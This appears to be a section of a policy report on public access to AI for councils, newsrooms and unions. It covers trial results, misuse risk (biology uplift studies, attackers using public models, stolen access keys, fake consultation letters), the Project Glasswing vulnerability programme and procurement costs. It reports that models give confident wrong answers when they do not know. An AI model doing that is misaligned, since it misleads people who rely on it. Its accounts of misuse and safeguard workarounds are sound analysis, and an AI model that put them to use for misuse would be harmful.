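Councils can also get this kind of AI without a commercial supplier. The British government's AI team built a transcription tool called Minute and tested it in 2025 with more than 400 users in 22 councils. According to the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*, Minute cost 50 pence per meeting and less than £3 per user a month to run. Some users said it halved the time they spent on notes. The trial was supposed to last six weeks, but 41% of the councils needed more than a month to get permission through their internal checks on data protection, equality and other risks.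 When the association asked who should host the tool in future, 41% of councils preferred central government, 23% favoured an open-source approach and none chose a commercial host. Minute is a modest example of public AI that works, although a note-taker is much easier to build than a frontier model.

### What the Copilot trials measured

Central departments have run larger tests than councils. Their staff do more policy work and have bigger IT teams, so the results apply only loosely to councils. From September to December 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*. The official report, Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), found that 82% of users said they would not want to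 go back to working without it. A separate trial covered 3,549 staff at the Department for Work and Pensions, mostly in central office roles (Markson, *Copilot trial*, 2026). *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, by Arzilli, Lynch and Page, estimates that they saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

The Department for Business and Trade was more sceptical of its own figures. It gave out 1,000 Copilot licences and asked staff to record each use for a week and estimate how long the job would have taken without it. The evaluators then adjusted the savings to account for outputs that nobody used and jobs that staff did only because they had Copilot. This cut the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours for making images into a loss of half an hour.

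They also watched people work. Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) gives the results for six Copilot users and five colleagues without it, with accuracy marked out of 5:

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
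| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The last row is based on only eleven people, so one good Excel user could change the result. Still, staff had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but those the evaluators watched were slower with it and made more mistakes. That should worry a council treasurer, even though models have improved a great deal since 2024.

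The department found no evidence that the saved time had made anyone more productive. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no difference, though the evaluators asked only six of them, so this is weak evidence of no effect. But some participants used the saved time for training or a lunchtime walk, which may be good for them without speeding up work such as deciding planning applications.

### Staff and residents who already have AI

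In many public bodies, staff started using AI before their employer provided any. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public workers in ten countries. In the EU countries, 65% used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Across the whole sample, 79% of users said it made them more productive and 29% said it had raised what their employer expected of them. The respondents came from an online survey panel, so they probably use AI more than most public workers do.

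Many council staff already have a chatbot, so the main benefit of guaranteeing them an account might be moving residents' data out of personal accounts. But providing the tool is not enough to govern its use. Stein (2026) reports in *Hi, how can I help?* that Lewisham, a London borough, gave its staff Copilot without a published AI policy or any scrutiny by councillors.

Residents also use AI, and Stein reports that those who use ChatGPT to write to Lewisham, a London borough, have sent it more and longer complaints, some with irrelevant references to "Federal Criminals". Fenning expects more objections to planning proposals as well. Some will come from people who could not have written one before, which is a gain for local democracy. But the council has to read them all, so its staff may be no less busy even with AI to help them.

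Councils also use AI to handle contact with residents, and the early figures are good. Hillingdon, another London borough, says automated voices handle more than 40% of its calls at about a twentieth of the cost of a human. Auckland Council says in *Council AI tool saves Aucklanders up to nine minutes per request* (2026) that residents who report a problem through its assistant save eight or nine minutes compared with phoning. In early testing, 80% found it easy to use, compared with 42% for the existing channels. These figures don't show whether reported problems, such as illegal dumping, get fixed sooner.

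### Grants won, and grants cancelled

San José, California, has trained more than 1,000 employees, about 15% of its workforce, to use AI, and some have built AI tools for their own jobs, according to StateScoop's *How San José trained 1,000 city employees*. Estimates of the time saved differ widely. City officials quoted in Route Fifty's *Training city staff on AI now can lead to better service delivery* (2025) put it at 10,000 to 20,000 hours for the first two classes, while the San José Mayor's Office's *San José Announces Graduation of AI Upskilling Program Cohort* puts it at just over 200 hours. Both sources report the same $50,000 saving on consultants, so they may well describe largely the same employees.

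Andrea Arjona, who works on transport for the city of San José, built an AI assistant to help write grant applications. With those applications, the city won $12 million of federal money for more than 100 electric vehicle chargers. Nobody can say whether it would have won the money without the assistant.

Smaller communities often can't apply for federal grants at all. According to Noveck (2026), Massachusetts estimates that its communities are eligible for about $17.5 billion in federal grants, and that local governments obtain less than 30% of it. Noveck runs AI for Impact, a programme at Northeastern University in which students build software with public bodies. Two students travelled around the state to ask local officials and tribal representatives what they needed, then built GrantWell, a free tool that helps towns understand a grant's requirements and draft an application. GrantWell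 is close to what supporters of universal access have in mind, because it offers strong AI for a specific job to places without a grant writer.

It is unclear whether GrantWell has won anyone a grant. AI for Impact's *What We've Built* (2026) reports that municipalities across the state have piloted it, but not how much money they won. The document does give figures for other tools, though some of them need care. For example, it credits a search engine for Boston's open data with saving residents more than 1.4 million hours, which is over two hours for every person in the city. For GrantWell, the useful figure would compare the grant money won by towns that used it with the money won by similar towns that didn't. The best outcome would be for towns to win grants that would otherwise go unclaimed, because no other town would lose money.

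The federal government has used the same technology to take grants away. In spring 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency gave ChatGPT descriptions of humanities grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to D.E.I. [diversity, equity and inclusion]?" They asked for a yes or no, with an explanation of less than 120 characters. Noveck reports that ChatGPT answered yes for a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis forced into slave labour.

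The government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. In May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled the cancellations unconstitutional and rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any bias (Collins (2026), *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). The Miami Herald quotes her finding of "not a scintilla of evidence" that staff had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons. The staff had plenty of access to AI. A stronger model might have sorted the grants more accurately, but the sorting itself was unlawful, and greater accuracy would not have made it fair. A council that screened housing applications this way would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

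### Newsrooms

Investigative reporters have mostly used AI to search more material than they could read. In Chicago, two small non-profit newsrooms, the Invisible Institute and City Bureau, trained a program called Judy to sort through thousands of police misconduct files. It picked out 54 allegations about missing people. The resulting series, *Missing in Chicago*, showed how badly the police had handled such cases and won the 2024 Pulitzer Prize for local reporting. Judy was an ordinary text classifier, far less capable than a free chatbot in 2026. The story depended on police records that the city had long tried to keep secret, and on reporters who knew what to look for in them.

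The New York Times did something similar in 2024 with more than 400 hours of leaked recordings of meetings held by a network of activists who disputed election results. Software transcribed the recordings and a language model helped find the important passages, which reporters then checked. CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California, runs Digital Democracy, a database of what state legislators say in hearings, how they vote and who gives them money. Its reporters used more than a million votes to show that Democrats vote "no" less than 1% of the time, and that many bills die because legislators don't vote.

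Michigan Radio built a tool called Minutes that transcribes recordings of city council meetings, so reporters can search many meetings without sitting through each one. The transcripts could be very useful in towns with no reporter, but someone would still have to question councillors about what they show, such as why a contract went to a relative.

These examples are better evidence of improved public work than most of the council figures, because the stories were published and some would have been impractical without the software. But they are a selection of successes, since newsrooms rarely write about the time they spend on patterns that turn out to be data errors. None of the projects compared a newsroom that had AI with a similar one that didn't.

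Errors are a bigger problem for newsrooms than for most offices because they can end up in print. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a syndicated summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to write the list, and nobody at either paper had checked it.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, is the largest test of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries marked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, appeared in 31% of answers, and 20% had major factual errors. ChatGPT, for example, still named Francis as pope after his death. Broadcasters compete with these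 assistants for an audience, and the answers date from mid-2025. The study also tested general questions about the news, which are harder for a model than searching files that a reporter has supplied. The results are still a good reason not to use a chatbot as a source.

Newer and stronger models have not all solved this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, on questions it fails to answer correctly. In October and November 2026 the rates for leading models were:

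| Model | Wrong guesses, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

These models are all strong, so a high general score is a poor guide to how often a model will guess when it doesn't have the answer. Suppose one model can correctly answer 70 of a reporter's 100 questions and guesses at 59% of the rest. It gives about 18 wrong answers, so about one in five of its answers is wrong. A weaker model that can correctly answer only 50 but guesses at 4% of the rest gives 2 wrong answers, or one in 26. The weaker model may be more useful to a fact-checker, even though it answers fewer questions correctly. This is another reason not to set the access floor by a general score alone.

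### Unions

There is very little evidence on what AI access has done for unions. No union seems to have published a trial showing that using AI led to higher pay for its members, more resolved grievances or a larger membership.

The uses are plausible. A grievance officer could ask a model to compare a complaint with the contract and with the outcomes of earlier cases. Before pay talks, a research officer could compare fifty contracts from other employers in an afternoon. An organiser could translate a leaflet into six languages. These uses would save time, and an overworked officer might then take up cases that the union now doesn't pursue. But a union would have to compare the number of cases it won before and after adopting AI to know whether AI helped, and winning might still depend more on the arbitrator.

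Ride-hailing drivers have come closest to a bargaining result, with the help of data analysis rather than chatbots. In 2025 researchers at Oxford University worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, to analyse records of 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers. The drivers had obtained the records by using their rights under data protection law. The researchers found that Uber's typical share of the fare had risen and that drivers were earning less per hour after it introduced a new pricing system. The analysis gave drivers a better argument, but they have not yet won a pay rise with it.

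Training has attracted more money than any of this. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union with about 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years, at less than $60 each. Free training meets a need, since teachers face AI in their classrooms whether they want it or not, but it mostly helps members do their jobs rather than helping the union bargain. Counting the teachers trained, the obvious measure of success, would not reveal whether pupils learn more or whether teachers get a say in which software their schools buy.

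### Where AI helped, and who was paying

The better results mostly came where someone who knew the subject could check the output quickly. A social worker who was in the room can tell whether the note is right, and a reporter can play back the recording. Fenning makes the same point about the councils' time savings. The institution also needed to hold the records already or have a legal way to get them. The people doing the work usually chose the task, as at San José, or helped shape the tool, as with Minute and GrantWell.

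The strength of the model was rarely the obstacle. Judy was primitive, and Minute costs 50 pence a meeting. This supports the view that a modest minimum level of access would be enough for much of this work, provided users also had help with privacy rules and time to check the output. These cases are weaker evidence about long investigations or contests against a well-equipped opponent, because hardly anyone has tried those with a frontier model and published the results.

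The cheapest way to get AI is often to accept it from the company that makes it, but this creates a conflict of interest for a watchdog. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft committed up to $10 million in money and credits to a programme for local newspapers, run by the Lenfest Institute, a journalism non-profit. The first five participants included The Philadelphia Inquirer and the owner of the Chicago Sun-Times. All five may some day need to investigate a data centre, a school contract or a layoff involving OpenAI or Microsoft. The Guardian and The Washington Post have signed agreements with OpenAI, while The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023.

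Similarly, the teachers' union may have to oppose a district that wants to replace tutoring with software from a company that funds the union's academy. Microsoft, which has a partnership with the AFL-CIO, also sells employers the AI that unions want to bargain over.

There is little evidence that any of this money has softened a story or a bargaining position, but such evidence would be hard to find, since a story that an editor decides not to pursue leaves no trace. Publishing the terms of the funding reduces the risk, and so does giving the funder no say over who gets the money. The ability to switch providers probably matters more. If a newsroom has built its archive search, transcripts and reporters' habits around one company's free credits, an editor who wants to investigate that company has to worry about whether the credits will be renewed. A portable public allowance like Frazier's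 would remove most of that worry, except when the newsroom is investigating the government that pays for it.

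## Whether broad access makes society less stable

A model that can search a council's zoning decisions can also help a swindler write fraudulent letters to the council's residents. Marginal risk is the harm that broad access adds beyond what attackers could do with tools they already have. It is a better measure than a list of crimes that involved AI, because some of those crimes could have happened without it. A fair test also has to count how much broad access helps people defend themselves.

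### Compared with what?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step test of marginal risk for open-weight models. To apply it to forged invoices, an old fraud against councils, an analyst would first describe who sends them and how. The analyst would then establish how much councils already lose and which checks they already make, such as phoning a supplier before paying into a new account. The last three steps are to estimate what AI adds, assess how easily councils could tighten their checks, and state what is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

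Researchers in 2024 thought open-weight models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but a lot in fake sexual images of real people, which anyone could make on a home computer. Their judgement about software looks weaker now. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, but by 2026 Anthropic had to set up a special programme to give them that lead.

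The answer also depends on which tools count as already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already released. If each new model makes an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, each release appears to add little risk, but after ten releases the attack is 63% more likely to succeed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers' shifting baselines could hide this kind of rise.

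*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that some developers' policies allow them to weaken their safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI objects that accidents such as bad health advice probably increase with the number of users, whatever competitors do.

The right baseline for this proposal depends on the decision. A government deciding whether the public should have access to a model at all should compare that access with a world without AI. A government deciding whether to subsidise a council's use of a model already on sale should compare the subsidy with the present, when criminals can already rent the same model for $20 a month. The subsidy may cause some accidents, but it adds very little to what criminals can do.

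### Biology

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory skills found no clear effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block some biology questions. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

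Only nine people succeeded, four in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). That is too few to show much, since the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

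AI users mostly did better on less demanding measures. Among them, 68.8% grew the cells, compared with 55.3% of people without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

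Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice the errors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had one representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

Novices did much better with AI when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, on problems that took up to 13 hours. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. The two results are consistent if AI could already supply much of the knowledge but little of the manual skill.

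Neither result settles the question for the models of late 2026. People in the laboratory trial started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Anthropic now treats Opus 5.5 as reaching its threshold for help with known kinds of weapons. A model that rarely gets a DNA sequence wrong would remove one of the obstacles that stopped beginners in 2025. The trial also left out trained biologists, who are better placed to use a model's advice, but it also spared participants the difficulty of setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

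Most of the institutions in this report lose little when a supplier is cautious about what its AI system will help with. A council loses almost nothing if its supplier blocks virology, though a small biotechnology company could lose a good part of its work.

### What attackers have done with public models

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) reported that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. In May 2026, however, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Google also reported the first case in which it believes someone used AI to develop a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the tool widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the plan first.

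Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a suspected Russian espionage operation against Ukrainian and other European governments, and criminals who stole data and threatened to publish it. Anthropic says individuals ran campaigns against many victims at once, which would have taken several skilled people a year earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) adds that two people, whom Anthropic described as undergraduates in China, targeted roughly fifty organisations.

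Criminals can harm small, little-known institutions by attacking their suppliers. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A town council that rents its planning system from such a company could have residents' records stolen without making any mistake.

All the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, models on general sale. This counts against the view that an upper limit alone makes the public tier safe. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. That is weak evidence that Fable's safeguards work, because the public had been able to use Fable for only about two months of the period.

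Company reports are limited because each company sees only the misuse of its own models that it catches. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, and it sells security products, so alarming stories may help its business. It banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking in the year to March 2026, and studied them all.

Official figures have a different weakness, which is that they don't measure how much harm AI added. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.877 billion lost to all reported internet crime, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau thinks the AI figures may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a voice or letter was fake. But the harm AI added could also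 be lower than $893 million, because some of these fraudsters would have got the money without it. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) links more accessible AI tools to a "velocity gap" that police have to close.

Public models have almost certainly increased cybercrime compared with a world without AI, though nobody knows by how much. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out a way to estimate the increase. For a given scenario, such as an extortion attack on a small business, the method calculates the risk if no attacker benefits from AI, then recalculates it as if all of them did.

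### Project Glasswing

The skill that helps an attacker find a software flaw also helps the software's owner find it first. To try to give owners a head start, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It offered Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

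The choice of partners makes sense because one repair to Windows or Firefox protects everybody who installs it. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Anthropic reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version. At a partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

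Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Its own figures show how the work piled up:

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate of high or critical flaws | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that turned out to be real | 1,587 |
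| Checked flaws that people confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the projects | 530 |
| Reported flaws that the projects had repaired | 75 |

The projects had fixed about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted flaws of every severity and found confirmed fixes for 97 of 1,596, or 6%. Anthropic points out that maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and that some fix flaws without announcing it. But it concedes that several maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies fixing their own code were much faster. Anthropic's business customers used a generally available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

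On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care, in more than 15 countries. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No small town's water supplier could meet that standard. It also predicts that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" will probably need the most advanced tools, at least a thousand times as many as had them in June.

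The prediction is plausible, even though Anthropic would profit from selling to all of them. As ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens* points out, defenders outside the programme face the same attackers without the same tool. The article also quotes the technology analyst Carmi Levy, who worries that every new participant gives thieves another place to steal access and cites two earlier breaches involving the model.

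Anthropic's solution is to share Mythos 5's results more widely than the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that a customer who receives only a suggested repair or an alert is much less dangerous than one who can type instructions. In August, Anthropic therefore let its business customers run security scans with Mythos 5 without giving them access to the model. It also set aside another $35 million in credits for open-source security.

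### Can small institutions install the repairs?

Most councils and newsrooms don't write their own software, so they need someone to install security fixes, not a model that finds new flaws. For email and other online services, the supplier installs the fixes, so a town using Microsoft's email probably benefited from Glasswing without noticing.

The problem is the equipment and programs that the town runs itself. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes network security products, contained over five times the usual number of fixes. If a town's IT officer spends an hour testing each of ten updates a month, a fivefold increase in updates would turn ten hours of work into fifty. Skipping updates is dangerous because criminals can use a published fix to find the flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance and two other security organisations concluded in a joint report,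 quoted by CyberScoop, that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

American local governments were already short of cybersecurity workers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Grant Program to Enhance State and Local Government AI Capacity* put the number of unfilled cybersecurity jobs nationwide at over 450,000 in 2025, with the shortage worst in the public sector because it pays less. By then, Congress had given states almost $1 billion for basic security measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in. Figures on how quickly small institutions install updates are hard to find, so it is unclear whether a head start of a few months is long enough for them.

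Guaranteed access to a bounded model would help with part of this. Anthropic lets everyone use its public models to review their own code, repair known problems and sort security alerts. For harder work, a town could hire a security company. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approved companies have been able since October to apply to use its less restricted models on a customer's systems. The customer receives a report or the repaired code but does not use the model itself. Forty towns could share one such contract, which would probably improve their security more than forty separate subscriptions. President Trump's executive order of 2 June also directed the federal cybersecurity agency to widen access to frontier models for state and local bodies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

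### Flooded consultations

People flooded public consultations before they had capable AI. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for views on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted 8.5 million of them, and a college student on the other side submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

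Language models make fake letters harder to spot because they can word each one differently. In 2019, Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, showed this by using an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments the government's website received, and people who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments.

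A council could lose control of a consultation much more easily than a federal agency could. Suppose 300 residents write in about a plan for 400 new homes, and one opponent sends 3,000 more letters from invented neighbours. The council's own AI could summarise all 3,300 in minutes, but 91% of them would be fake, and a better model would still be summarising the same letters.

Software that detects AI-written text would be the wrong remedy even if it worked, because it would flag tenants who honestly use a chatbot to write their own objections along with a landlord who invents a hundred tenants. Checking that respondents exist would expose the invented tenants, but it would also make it harder for people who have no fixed address or who fear their landlord to take part. Councils can also judge objections by their reasons instead of counting them, which makes the 3,000 letters much less useful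 to whoever sent them.

Foreign governments may also take an interest in local questions. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to pose as Americans and complain that data centres were raising electricity bills. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI found no sign that they had spread beyond one platform. Anthropic says the same of most influence operations it has caught. OpenAI builds data centres, so it has an interest in how the public sees people who oppose them. Many residents worry about their electricity bills, and a council that dismissed these residents as foreign bots would do more damage than the posts did.

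### Political advertising

AI also makes campaign advertisements, including fake videos of an opponent, cheap to produce. Suppose two candidates for mayor use the same model, but one has $90,000 to show advertisements to voters and the other has $10,000. The richer candidate can still reach far more people.

Guaranteeing every union and small business the same AI allowance may be worthwhile, but it wouldn't ensure equal influence, because a few might use it heavily while most barely used it.

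An upper limit on general ability would do little about any of this, because a campaign can fake a candidate's words without a frontier model. Disclosure rules could apply to every campaign, whatever model it used. Local newsrooms could also use AI to help check suspicious videos. This is one of the few gains for defenders in politics that a floor would directly support.

### Known institutions and anonymous users

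Small institutions can do harm themselves. A council might use AI to reject benefit claims unlawfully, and a restaurant might invent bad reviews of its rival. But they have names, addresses and something to lose, so their victims can complain to a regulator or sue. Most of the people in the threat reports tried to hide who they were, and a public guarantee of access that required proof of identity would exclude many of them.

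However, that check would not lower the risk much as long as the same people can buy the same models elsewhere. Verification makes much difference only for abilities that are not on general sale, and even then it can fail in two ways.

Thieves can steal a trusted user's access. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals took an organisation's access key, a kind of password for programs, and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Suppose 100,000 small institutions had guaranteed access and 1% of them had a key stolen each year. If each key were used for three weeks, criminals would be using nearly 60 stolen keys at any time. Thieves with keys to a bounded model would save some money and hide their identities, while those with keys to a restricted model would get abilities they could not otherwise buy from the company.

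Anthropic therefore sets stricter requirements for users who want more access. Vetted users have to give up permanent keys by 15 December 2026 and use a sign-in method that resists fake login pages. Anthropic and the US government together review every new organisation that applies for the highest level of access. Individuals can apply for the lowest level, so a town with one IT officer isn't too small to qualify, but a town that needs help with security could find the security requirements hard to meet.

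The other weakness is that a genuine institution may have bad aims. The Next Web reports that a consultant, who Anthropic believes worked with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards and bypassed a legal requirement for court orders. An identity check would have confirmed that the intelligence service was genuine. The system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

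Biology is similar. Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists used its models in ways that might have supported weapons development, though it did not claim that the scientists meant any harm. In one case, somebody wanted help with a grant application for risky virus research at a military institute. Knowing who the applicant is does not reveal what the institute will do with the results.

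### Which tier each danger counts against

A danger is a reason to refuse small institutions a bounded model only if the model can cause the harm and the guarantee would give the model to people who could not otherwise get it. A bounded model can be used for fraud, fake comments and deceptive advertising, but the people who would use it this way can already get one. These are real harms of selling capable AI to the public and reasons to monitor heavy use better, but a town council's allowance hardly adds to them. Accidents meet both conditions, which is one more reason to pay for training and checking along with the tokens.

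The risks of advanced hacking and help with biological weapons are mainly objections to wider access to the restricted tier. They are a stronger objection to giving watchdogs the strongest systems than to the access floor, because every newsroom with an unrestricted model would be a target for theft. For cyber defence, scans that return only repairs avoid most of this danger. Such scans would not satisfy a reporter who wanted to question the model freely, and supporters of giving watchdogs the strongest systems can fairly reply that leaving those systems to a few companies and officials is also dangerous.

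The division depends on the limit holding. If public models began to substantially help somebody trying to start an epidemic, it would be sensible to restrict that ability for every user, and a council could keep the rest of the model. If the ability spread through open-weight models instead, taking away the council's AI would protect nobody, and the money would be better spent on vaccines and on people to install software updates.

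## How access would be delivered and paid for

If a legislature decided that every small institution should have a capable model, somebody would still have to sign the contracts, open the accounts and pay the bills. The way they did it would affect who can read a newsroom's files and what a council can do when its supplier raises prices. Governments, companies and charities have tried or proposed five arrangements:

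| Arrangement | Who pays for use | Confidential files | How long it lasts | Changing supplier | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account that works with any certified provider | A public fund | As safe as the certification rules require | While the legislature funds it | Easy, apart from saved work and custom tools | Someone to choose and set up a model |
| Bulk purchase by government | The institution, at a discount | One set of negotiated terms | Until the contract ends | Easy only if several suppliers take part | Someone to set up the model and watch spending |
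| Credits from an AI company | The company | The company's usual terms | Until the company stops | Hard, because credits work with one supplier | Someone to set up the model |
| Shared public service running open-weight models | A public body or donors | Potentially the safest | While the funding lasts | Fairly easy, because another host can run the same model | Few in the institution, but the service needs engineers |
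| Public library | The library | Unsuitable | While the library can afford it | The library decides | Librarians who can teach |

### The OpenAI agreement with the US government

The United States has the largest bulk purchase so far. On 10 September 2026 OpenAI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced an agreement that runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. The licence fee for ChatGPT falls from $15 per user a month to zero, and usage costs half the standard price (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). OpenAI extended the same offer to all state, local and tribal governments. Towns don't have to commit to a minimum order, and GSA says they can buy directly, through a reseller or through a cloud marketplace.

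The agreement covers about 23 million public employees but not newsrooms, unions or small businesses, so it reaches one of the four groups in the proposal. Besides a discounted chatbot, it gives councils access to Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, also at half price. OpenAI will approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue. A town that wants Daybreak Red, which covers riskier work such as testing whether an attack succeeds, has to apply and pay the full rate.

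A council with 200 employees would save 200 × $15 × 12 = $36,000 a year in licence fees. That is a real saving only if it would otherwise have bought 200 licences, and the cost of usage could easily matter more. Assume that each employee has 20 short exchanges with the model every working day, and that ten of them also start one agent job a day as big as the search through the old zoning decisions. With 220 working days a year, and the same $10 per million tokens as before, the annual bill looks like this:

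| | Standard price | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fees | $36,000 | $0 |
| Chat, 200 people | $13,200 | $6,600 |
| Agent jobs, 10 people | $110,000 | $55,000 |
| Total | $159,200 | $61,600 |

Ten people with agents cost this council more than eight times as much as 200 people with a chatbot. The treasurer therefore needs the spending controls in OpenAI's offer more than the free licences.

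The assumed token price is reasonable for a strong model. *Evolution of apps*, a personal blog post, puts Fable 5 at $50 per million tokens, probably for text the model writes. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic charged a fifth as much for text the model read as for text it wrote. At that ratio, a job in which Fable 5 read 4.5 million tokens and wrote half a million would cost $70, compared with the $50 assumed here.

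The discount ends in December 2028. If the council were still working the same way in January 2029 and had to pay standard prices, its bill would be about 2.6 times as high. Federal agencies have already faced a milder price increase. In August 2025 OpenAI offered each agency a year of ChatGPT for $1, but under the new agreement, they pay for what they use. A GSA official said the first deals let agencies try the technology before making a long purchase, and called charging by use "the next logical step". Companies also normally charge this way for products they expect customers to keep. GSA says it is renewing other companies' expiring offers "where appropriate", which does not guarantee the same price.

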